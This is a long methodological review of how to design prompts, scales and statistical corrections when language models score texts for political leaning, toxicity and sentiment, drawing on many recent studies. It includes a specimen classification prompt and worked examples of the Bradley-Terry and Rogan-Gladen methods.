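Both studies found that toxicity scores depend on the design more than sentiment scores do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff sound more optimistic than Jo and colleagues because they judge reliability mainly by averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. In their study, the errors for single sentences are 6% and 10% of the scale's length, about the size of the shifts Jo and colleagues found.

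The studies also report different effects for the choice of model, but they measured different things. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared models with one another and call model choice the main source of variation. Jo and colleagues compared each model with itself on another scale and attribute less than 3% of the variation in their results to model choice. A model that is too harsh on every scale would stand out in the first comparison but not in the second.

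Neither study shows that a scorer that does well on sentiment will also do well on politics. A film review usually makes the critic's opinion plain, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentences came from a model asked to produce a range of sentiment. A scorer placing a news report has to know which side a policy or phrase belongs to in that country, and many reports lean neither way. A model that can use the whole scale when the evidence is obvious may still fail to recognise a mild slant.

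### How many points, and whether to allow decimals

A three-point scale is easy to define and to check against human labels, but it can't record a mild leaning. The scorer must call a slightly left-wing report either left or centre, and a cautious scorer will choose centre. A 21-point scale avoids this problem, but nobody can explain in words how a 13 differs from a 14.

Jo and colleagues found that agreement with the outlet labels fell as whole-number scales grew longer, from a macro-F1 of 0.58 with 3 points to 0.48 with 21. Short scales therefore seem better, but part of the fall could come from the rule that counts scores from -3 to +3 as centre.

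Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six tasks, none of them political. Agreement between the average human and model scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. The team recommends 0 to 5, but each task had only 25 items, and 0 to 10 did best on one task. Raters could also use fractions on all three scales, so the study tested the choice of endpoints more than the number of available answers.

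A five- or seven-point scale is a sensible compromise for measuring political leaning. It includes an option for a slight leaning and has few enough points to define each one.

Finer scales gave smaller errors in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results, but probably not because they improved the models' judgement. For sentiment, the typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 with two decimals and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 0.41 on a scale from 1 to 7. The human averages contain fractions, so even a perfect scorer limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would miss them by about a quarter of a point. If rounding errors and scoring errors are independent, and the scoring errors follow a bell curve, rounding alone would raise a typical error of 0.33 to about 0.40, which is nearly the whole difference.

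Allowing decimals makes scores depend less on the number of points on the scale. When Jo and colleagues changed that number, scores shifted by 6.8% of the scale's length with decimals and 12.8% without. But the models still favoured whole numbers and the midpoint when they could use decimals, so allowing decimals won't stop scores from clustering at those values.

### Signed or unsigned

A signed scale, which runs from negative to positive, suits a quality with two opposite sides but works poorly for one that runs from none to a lot. The models in Jo and colleagues' test apparently treated 0 as "not toxic" even on scales that began below zero. When decimals were allowed, they placed 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third of signed scales, more than twice the share on unsigned scales.

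Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same problem on their scale from -3 to +3, where the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. If a scorer gives a harmless sentence a 0 on that scale, the score converts to a 4 out of 7, which the human raters' instructions described as "moderately toxic". Changing only the scale moved the average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. The problem shrank when the prompt explained what each number meant.

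People also react to negative numbers on a rating scale. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which survey respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from -5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. The respondents took a negative number to mean the opposite of the quality, not just its absence.

Political leaning has two opposite sides, so a signed scale is the natural choice, and its zero is easy to explain. It still needs a check, because switching between signed and unsigned scales also moved some political sentences to a different third of the range. A simpler risk is that software that searches the reply for the first digit will record -2 as 2 and count a left-wing text as right-wing.

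### What to write beside the numbers

Models tend to choose familiar numbers when the ends of a scale are unusual. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 main scales and several extra ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model gave 79% of the answers the top mark. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, given to 58.5% of the answers. A 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 out of 100, so the answers seemed worse although only the scale had changed.

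Nobody would choose that scale for a real study, but the team's remedy is useful on ordinary scales too. They told the model to give the top score to a fully correct or excellent answer. This reduced the share of scores that differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100. The share fell from 65% to 3% for mathematics answers, but only from 97% to 72% for open-ended questions. Listing every permitted number helped less in nearly every comparison.

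A political prompt should likewise say what earns a score at either end. The usual labels, such as "far left" and "far right", work poorly because they describe an ideology, not the strength of a slant. An editorial that urges readers to vote Democratic is as slanted as a newspaper article gets, but few people would call it far left. A scorer that gives it -1 on a scale from -2 to +2 may be following the label correctly, but the result will look like endpoint compression. Labelling the end of the scale "openly argues for the left" avoids this confusion.

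### Keeping or removing the midpoint

If a scorer overuses the midpoint, one obvious response is to remove it. Some evidence suggests that offering a neutral answer encourages models to give one. In early tests for *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), GPT-4o seemed more likely to stay neutral between two scenarios when the prompt listed neutrality as an option.

But without a midpoint the scorer has to guess a side for every balanced text, so it can no longer mistake partisan texts for neutral ones but will report a leaning in texts that have none. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 left-wing, 60 balanced and 20 right-wing articles, and the scorer labels all the partisan ones correctly.

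| | Left | Centre | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint available, all correct | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| No midpoint, guesses evenly | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| No midpoint, guesses left 70% of the time | 62 | 0 | 38 | -0.24 |
| No midpoint, always guesses left | 80 | 0 | 20 | -0.60 |

Guesses split evenly between the two ends of the scale leave the average correct but make a mostly balanced newspaper look completely polarised. If the software keeps only the most probable answer, a tiny tilt in the guesses is enough to produce the result in the last row.

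The same problem affects research on chatbots' own politics, which often relies on questionnaires with no neutral answer. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left-wing lean measured in these tests may come from the questionnaire format. The model it studied gave balanced replies to all 84 prompts when it could answer freely.

By contrast, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a third option, which let models skip a question or decline to answer, rarely changed their measured preference by more than five percentage points in tests of social bias. Those tests measure which group a model prefers, so they provide little evidence of how many news articles a scorer would call balanced.

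*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites a 2005 study by Johns as finding that a midpoint makes a survey more valid when many people really are neutral, and less valid on polarising topics. By that reasoning, a scorer of general news needs a midpoint, because much of the news is neutral. The case for removing it is stronger for a collection of campaign speeches.

A forced choice can also test whether the scorer detected a leaning that the original scale didn't record. The researcher takes the texts that scored 0 but that human readers placed on one side, and asks the scorer to label each one "left" or "right". If its answers match the readers' much more than half the time, it had detected some of the leaning.

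### A separate "cannot tell" answer

A midpoint score can't replace a "cannot tell" answer, because it could mean either that the text is balanced or that it is unclear. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) recommends letting human annotators answer "can't solve", so that researchers can measure ambiguity directly and find the texts that cause it.

Models may choose "unknown" too often when it is offered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three small commercial models true-or-false logic puzzles, then added "unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every puzzle had a definite answer, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described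 the irrelevant word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then took the puzzles that the models had answered with "unknown" and removed that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with about 80% for all the puzzles and 50% expected from guessing. These puzzles were therefore harder than most, and the "unknown" answers reflected some real doubt, but the models had also chosen "unknown" for many puzzles they could work out. Adding "unknown" to ordinary four-answer questions had little effect, which is mildly encouraging for political prompts with several answers.

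Models can misplace partisan texts in any catch-all category in the same way. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three open models labelled tweets about abortion as for, against or neither. Human annotators labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against, but Mistral and Qwen labelled only 43.9% that way and Zephyr 27.9%. The models put many of the tweets they missed under "neither".

A "cannot tell" option is still worth including because its misuse is easy to see. The prompt should limit it to texts too short or ambiguous to place, and the researcher should rerun a sample of those texts without the option.

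### Definitions, rubrics and examples

A clear definition helps both people and models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three doctoral students, all following the same written instructions. The models tended to disagree about the same texts as the students did. When the team clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among the students and between students and models. They also warn against making instructions too mechanical, because a rule such as counting keywords is easy to repeat but usually misses the concept.

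A rubric goes further than a definition by splitting the quality into parts. Under the political rubric of Jo and colleagues, the models scored five parts before giving an overall score: attitudes to parties and politicians, economic policy, social values, law and order, and equality between groups. The rubric did not make scores more stable when the scale changed, and it lowered agreement with the outlet labels for every model on every scale. Average macro-F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.51.

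Because those labels describe outlets, lower agreement doesn't prove that the scores got worse. But the rubric may well have pulled the scores towards the centre. A single sentence seldom covers more than one of the five parts, so a model following the instructions would give several neutral scores before the overall one. The prompt told the models not to average the parts, but earlier scores in a reply can still influence later ones.

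Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed prompts helped more, but only for toxicity, where the typical error for a sentence fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points. The error for sentiment barely changed. Their longest prompt included a description of each point on the scale, scored examples and steps to follow, so the results can't show which of these helped. Unlike the rubric, the prompt didn't require separate scores for parts of the quality, which may be why it worked better.

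Scored examples have helped more than any other single addition to the prompt, at least for the clock drawings, where 30 examples more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy at the top of the scale. Examples can also anchor scores, so a political prompt needs the same number at each point of the scale, including some that are only mildly slanted. None should come from the test set.

### Reasoning effort and the form of the request

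More reasoning takes more computation and seems to change little. Jo and colleagues ran their three open models at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of texts that changed category after a switch between signed and unsigned scales fell by 2.6 percentage points. For a switch between decimals and whole numbers, it fell by 1.1 percentage points. For a change in the number of points on the scale, it did not fall, and for Qwen it rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

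Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied reasoning effort only when the models marked answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy was 96.4% with low effort and 96.5% with medium. Neither study tested whether reasoning leads to fewer false zeros in political scores, so a researcher should try both settings on the balanced test set before paying for the higher one.

The form of the request can matter more. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the same request. When a model repeated one version, its labels agreed closely (a median kappa of 0.91). Between versions, agreement fell to 0.76. These were the average effects on the share of tweets with each label:

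| Change to the request | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions in one reply, offensive language first | +2.7 points | +2.3 points |
| Model also states its confidence | +2.3 points | -1.0 point |

Sending six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points. It raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so a researcher can't correct for the effect of batching with a standard adjustment. The safest plan is to send one text per request and ask only for what the study needs.

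### A specimen prompt

With the prompt below, the model classifies the text as political or not before rating the direction and strength of its leaning, which keeps non-political texts separate from balanced ones. The answers are words, so the model's tendency to pick certain numbers can't affect them, and there is a separate answer for a slight leaning. The wording is untested and would need changes for another country.

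> Answer three questions about the text below. Judge only what the text says. Do not guess who published it, do not infer a leaning from the topic alone, and do not count opinions that the author merely quotes.
>
> 1. **Content.** Is the text about politics, government or a disputed public issue? Answer "political" or "not political". If it is not political, answer "none" to questions 2 and 3.
>
> 2. **Direction.** Which side of American politics does the text as a whole favour? Answer "left", "right", "balanced" or "cannot tell". Use "balanced" if it favours neither side. Use "cannot tell" only if the text is too short or too ambiguous to judge.
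>
> 3. **Strength.** If you answered "left" or "right", how strongly does the text favour that side? Answer "slightly" if the leaning shows only in the choice of words or facts, "clearly" if most readers would notice it, and "strongly" if the text openly argues for that side. Otherwise answer "none".
>
> Reply with the three answers only, separated by semicolons.
>
> Text: [insert one text]

The software can then convert the answers to a scale from -3 (strongly left) to +3 (strongly right), with "balanced" as 0. "Not political" and "cannot tell" should stay in their own columns.

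Asking all three questions in one reply takes fewer calls, but a mistake in an early answer affects the later ones. If the model wrongly labels an editorial about school meals "not political", it skips the question about direction. If many partisan texts in the balanced test set are labelled "not political", the first question needs a broader definition of "political", and if many are labelled "balanced", the scorer still has centre collapse. Sending the questions separately for about a hundred texts would show whether the first answer is influencing the others.

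## Getting finer scores and correcting the rest

A researcher whose scorer returns too many zeros can try to get finer scores by using its probabilities or having it compare texts. If that isn't possible or doesn't help enough, the researcher can use a hand-labelled sample to correct the totals.

### The probability-weighted score

If s is a permitted score and P(s) is the probability the model gives it, then

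weighted score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence. In this invented example, the five permitted scores have a total probability of 90% for each article:

| | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Most probable score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a strike | 9% | 27% | 45% | 9% | 0% | 0 | -0.40 |
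| Report on a budget | 0% | 9% | 63% | 18% | 0% | 0 | +0.10 |

For the strike report, the products add up to -0.36, and dividing by 0.9 gives -0.40.

The method reads the probabilities of a single token, so it misreads scores that take up two. A model may split 85 into 8 and 5, or -2 into a minus sign and 2. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an AI safety study, caught this problem in time. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, coherence scores of 85 out of 100 would have been read as 8, and the study's quality filter would then have rejected every reply without an error message. Licht and colleagues avoided the problem by using a scale from 1 to 9. For political leaning, a researcher can number the answers from 1 to 7, describe each in words, and convert them to a scale from -3 to +3 afterwards.

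A mistake in the division can also make scores cluster. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies an exponential function to the probabilities before dividing. If the model were certain that a text deserved 100 out of 100, this formula would give it about 51. The paper's explanation refers to logits, the raw values from which a model computes its probabilities, and for those the exponential is correct. The software may therefore work properly, but anyone who copies the formula as printed will pull every score toward the middle.

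### How much the average helps

The main comparison of weighted averages with single answers comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Four models judged pairs of chatbot answers, and the team checked how often they favoured the better one, counting a tie as half right. The weighted average beat the most probable answer in 92 of 120 combinations of model, task and prompt. These are the results on one benchmark when two of the models scored each answer separately from 1 to 9:

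| | Accuracy, most probable score | Accuracy, weighted average | Pairs tied on the most probable score | Tied pairs that the average ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from breaking ties. For GPT-4o, raising the credit for the 17% of pairs that were tied from 50% to 72% adds 3.7 points of the total 4-point gain. This is encouraging for a political scorer that gives many zeros, since those zeros all tie with each other, but the test measured answer quality, not political leaning.

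Lengthening the scale alone did not reliably reduce ties. Going from 9 points to 99, with only the most probable score kept, cut ties from 35% to 24% for Llama but raised them from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

Weighted averages helped less when the models had to explain themselves briefly before giving a score. Their probabilities became more concentrated, with the average spread for GPT-4o falling from 10.3% of the scale's length to 3.9%. Removing the explanation raised accuracy on the same benchmark by an average of 6.5 percentage points for weighted averages, but only 1.4 for most probable scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model loses its initial uncertainty once it has committed to one line of reasoning.

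Asking for an explanation did help smaller models when they chose directly between two answers. The team also tried only one way of asking for it in each setting, and the models date from 2024. A researcher who wants weighted averages from a current model should start with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

Some models' probabilities are unreliable even without written reasoning. Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted averages usually matched or beat ordinary scores, but not for Qwen3 14B. For such models, they trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on internal activations, and it recovered information about quality that the probabilities lacked. Probes need labelled examples, and they work only with open models because they require access to the model's internals.

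### When the probabilities are hidden

Some companies reveal only the 20 most probable tokens. With GPT-4o, Licht and colleagues found that at least one of their nine scores was usually missing from this list for more than 90% of texts. The missing scores have a limited effect, because any token outside the top 20 has a probability below 5%, and usually far below. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) filled such gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tiny probability, and the exact value made no measurable difference to its results.

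If a company doesn't reveal probabilities, the alternative is to average repeated answers, but this takes many requests. For the strike report, single answers would have a standard deviation of 0.8, so an average of ten could easily fall anywhere from -0.9 to +0.1. Even an average of 100 would have a margin of error of about 0.16.

An average for a whole newspaper needs far fewer requests per article. A single random answer has the same expected value as the weighted score, and over many articles the random errors largely cancel out. With one random answer for each of 1,000 articles like the strike report, the margin of error for the newspaper's average would be about 0.05. The researcher has to leave the temperature, which controls random variation, at 1. Lower settings make the most probable answer even more likely, so the scores become concentrated again.

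Neither method helps much when the model is nearly certain. If it gives a score of 0 a probability of 99%, 100 repetitions have a 37% chance of all returning 0. In Licht and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B was so confident about the campaign advertisements that its weighted scores bunched near the bottom and top of the scale, like its direct scores of 1 and 8. Its weighted scores ranked the advertisements almost as well as Qwen 2.5 72B's (their correlations with the human reference were 0.89 and 0.91), but their typical error was more than twice as large as Qwen's.

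### Comparing texts in pairs

In a pairwise comparison, the model reads two texts and says which is further right. It never gives a number, so it can't favour one. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns many such answers into a position z for each text:

probability that text i is judged further right than text j = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ))

Two texts at the same position each win half the time. A text one unit further right wins 73% of the time, and one two units further right wins 88%. Software finds the positions that best fit all the results.

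The method has a serious limitation for measuring leaning, because it estimates only the differences between positions. Adding 5 to every z leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model has no neutral point. It can rank a hundred editorials from left to right even if all are left-wing, but it can't estimate what share of them are neutral. To set a zero point, the researcher can include texts that human readers judged balanced and subtract their average position from all the others.

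The fullest test in political science is by Licht and colleagues, who used three existing sets of texts:

- 334 survey responses, compared by how much fear of immigration they express
- 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, compared by negativity
- 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, compared by how much the speaker is grandstanding

People had already compared thousands of pairs from each set, and the Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into reference scores. Licht and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparisons by chatbots measure these qualities better than plain scores do, and that weighted scores are better still. But whether weighted scores beat pairwise comparisons depends on the measure used, as these results for Qwen 2.5 72B show. Each prompt included five examples, and the errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

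| | Rank correlation, pairs | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Typical error, pairs | Typical error, weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Weighted scores ordered the texts more accurately in all three sets, but pairwise comparisons gave smaller errors in two. The error measure may favour pairwise comparisons, because the reference scores also came from the Bradley-Terry model and so probably have a similar distribution.

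The human reference was not perfect either. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, compared 60 pairs of survey responses on which the reference and Qwen's weighted scores strongly disagreed, without knowing which method had given which answer. A majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the reference on one. The other 18 had no winner.

### What pairs cost

A collection of 1,000 texts has 499,500 possible pairs. Models tend to favour the first or second text they read, so each pair should be compared in both orders, which takes nearly a million requests, compared with 1,000 for direct scoring. A sample of pairs is enough, however. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used 13,952 comparisons for 1,271 arguments, or about 22 for each argument. *From Weights to Words* (2026) sampled about 30 per item and discarded any pair whose result changed with the order.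 According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), earlier research found that counting wins works as well as the Bradley-Terry model when every pair is available, but slightly worse when some are missing.

Discarding inconsistent pairs wastes information, because the model may be confident in one order and nearly undecided in the other. With Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues got 73.1% accuracy by averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner, compared with 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the verdicts.

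Comparisons can also contradict one another. A model may judge text A further right than B, and B further right than C, but C further right than A. It may also call A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. *TrustJudge* found such contradictions in 15.2% of the small groups of answers that Llama 3.1 70B compared. Most involved ties. Using the probabilities from both orders to settle each comparison reduced the rate to 4.4%.

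A cheaper option for a large collection is to train a small model on pairs that people have compared, then use it to score each text alone. Licht and colleagues did this with DeBERTa, which is about a hundredth the size of the largest models they prompted. After training on 1,000 pairs, it ranked the congressional statements better than the best prompted model (a correlation of 0.70, against 0.66), but it was behind on the survey responses (0.83 against 0.87) and the advertisements (0.88 against 0.92). With 2,000 pairs, it also moved ahead on the survey responses.

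Researchers can also check direct scores against human comparisons. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, by Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), 22 models scored arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* from 0 (left) to 100 (right). Crowdworkers then compared 934 pairs drawn from 100 of these arguments. Agreement between the models' rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.52 to about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's headline figure of 0.86 applies only to pairs on which both the people and the models were confident.

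Individual human comparisons were noisy, with all three readers giving the same answer for only about a quarter of the pairs. But the combined rankings were stable. The ranking from readers who chose the more left-wing argument and the ranking from readers who chose the more right-wing one had an agreement of 0.89. Robinson and colleagues conclude that people find comparisons easier than absolute judgements. Their evidence is weak, because the readers who judged arguments one at a time answered a different question, whether the argument was political at all.

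### Averaging several scorers

Averaging the scores from a panel helps if its members make different mistakes, because one that puts a text too far left can offset another that puts it too far right. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Suppose each member correctly scores 30% of left-wing texts as -1 and gives the rest a 0. The panel's average score for left-wing texts is then -0.3, however many members it has.

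A majority vote makes this worse. Even if three such scorers make their mistakes independently, the majority will label a left-wing text correctly only 22% of the time. With nine scorers, that falls to 10%. Voting makes the scorers' usual answer even more common, so it improves accuracy only where each scorer is usually right.

In practice, chatbots' mistakes are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent scorers the panel was worth:

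effective number of scorers = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of scorers and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine scorers and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more scorers with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the panel on this set of sentences, and better on two other sets.

All nine models also mislabelled the same 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of these shared errors came from overusing "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

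Panels have done slightly better with political texts. In the study by Robinson and colleagues, panels reached an agreement of about 0.80 with the human ranking, compared with 0.78 for the best single model. But among the clearly political arguments from which the team drew its test set, the average score from 12 models never fell below 10 or rose above 90. Television debates may contain few arguments that extreme, but averaging also makes extreme scores rare, because the average is extreme only when nearly every model gives an extreme score.

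More elaborate ways of combining scores bring modest gains. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) combined the scorers' full probabilities and set each scorer's weight separately for each text. This raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.039 over the best single scorer and improved it in 12 of 16 tests. Kohli found that established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A panel may be more useful for choosing which texts to label by hand, since disagreement between scorers marks the doubtful ones.

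### Correcting the totals

If the scorer's mistakes are consistent, a researcher can estimate their rates from a hand-labelled sample and use them to correct the totals. Suppose a scorer labels 12% of a newspaper's articles left, 79% centre and 9% right. In the hand-labelled sample, it labelled 30% of left-wing articles left and 30% of right-wing articles right, labelled the rest centre, and never mislabelled a centrist article. The newspaper's true left share is then 12 / 0.30 = 40%, its right share is 9 / 0.30 = 30%, and the remaining 30% is centrist.

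The result depends heavily on the retention rates. This is what happens if only the left rate changes:

| Retention rate on the left | True left share | True centre share | True right share | Average leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 22% | 30% | -0.18 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | -0.10 |
| 35% | 34% | 36% | 30% | -0.04 |

A hand-labelled sample with 100 left-wing articles would estimate a rate of 30% to within about 9 percentage points. The true left share could then be from 31% to 57%. Four hundred left-wing articles would narrow that range to 35–47%.

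Real scorers also label some centrist and right-wing articles as left. A standard formula, the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, allows for this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that the recorded share combines correct labels and false ones:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true left share, p is the recorded one, q₁ is the retention rate for left-wing articles, and q₀ is the share of all other articles that the scorer doesn't label as left-wing. With p = 0.12, q₁ = 0.30 and q₀ = 1, the formula gives 40% again. If the scorer labels just 3% of the other articles as left-wing, q₀ is 0.97 and the formula gives 33%.

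The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is small when a scorer barely distinguishes left-wing articles from the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. Too few labels have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a set of film recommendations was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected percentages came out below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates and a way to decide how many labels of each kind to collect.

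Because retention rates can differ between newspapers, each newspaper needs its own hand-labelled sample.

### Correcting averages and regressions

More general methods estimate the scorer's average error directly, without dividing by a retention rate. Suppose the newspaper published 10,000 articles and the researcher labels a random 500 by hand. The scorer's average for all 10,000 is -0.03. In the sample, the hand labels average 0.07 lower than the scores, so the corrected average is -0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

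*Design-based supervised learning* applies this idea to each article. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each score with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the chatbot's answer and anything else known about the article. Y is the human label, R is 1 if the article has one and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose that article for labelling. An unlabelled article keeps its prediction. If π is 5%, each labelled article represents 20 articles, so the formula multiplies the error in its prediction by 20. The corrected values make no sense individually, but averages and regressions based on them are right on average, even if the chatbot is badly biased.

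This works only if the researcher knows every article's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero, so labelling whichever articles seem easiest breaks the method. The researcher may label a higher proportion of the articles that scored 0, where most of the errors are, as long as π reflects the higher proportion.

Angelopoulos and colleagues published a closely related method, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. For an average, a later version of it is

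corrected average = average human label in the sample + λ × (average score in the collection − average score in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation for the 10,000 articles, while setting λ = 0 leaves out the chatbot's scores. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error, so a useless scorer gets almost no weight. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently tested the original version and found its confidence intervals reliable, unlike those of an earlier method.

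Egami and colleagues tested their own method on existing datasets, using 100 hand labels for each. On a news dataset with three categories, the language model was right only 40% of the time, and its estimates of each category's share were off by 10.6 percentage points on average. The correction removed this bias, and the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true share 95% of the time, up from 4%.

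But the model's labels added little to the human ones. The typical error was 4.5 points with the correction and 4.7 points with the 100 hand labels alone. On a misinformation dataset, where the model was right 78% of the time, the typical errors were 4.3 and 5.0 points.

In the newspaper example, if the scorer keeps 30% of left and right labels, the 500 hand labels and 10,000 scores together are about as informative as 700 hand labels alone. If it kept 90%, they would be as informative as about 3,400. Correction can make a poor scorer's results unbiased, but a better scorer or prompt saves far more hand labelling.

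These methods also treat the human labels as correct. If the labels describe the outlet instead of the article, the corrected average will too, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the approach to human labels that contain errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) replaces trusted labels with several imperfect measurements. A researcher who uses several chatbots as those measurements has to account for the errors they share.

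### What no correction can restore

Corrected totals don't show which articles the scorer got wrong. In the example with recorded shares of 12%, 79% and 9%, of every 79 articles labelled centre, 28 are really left-wing, 30 centrist and 21 right-wing. The correction recovers these numbers, but all 79 articles still have the same score. If the researcher has only that score, the best guess for any one of them is a 35% chance of being left-wing, 38% centrist and 27% right-wing.

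The correction therefore doesn't help a reader tell whether a particular article is slanted, or help a researcher rank articles or pick out the most partisan ones. Comparing two journalists at the newspaper requires hand-labelled articles by both, because the correction for the whole newspaper doesn't show whether the scorer missed more of one journalist's slant than the other's. To tell the 79 articles apart, someone has to read them, or the researcher has to get the scorer's probabilities or have it compare the articles.
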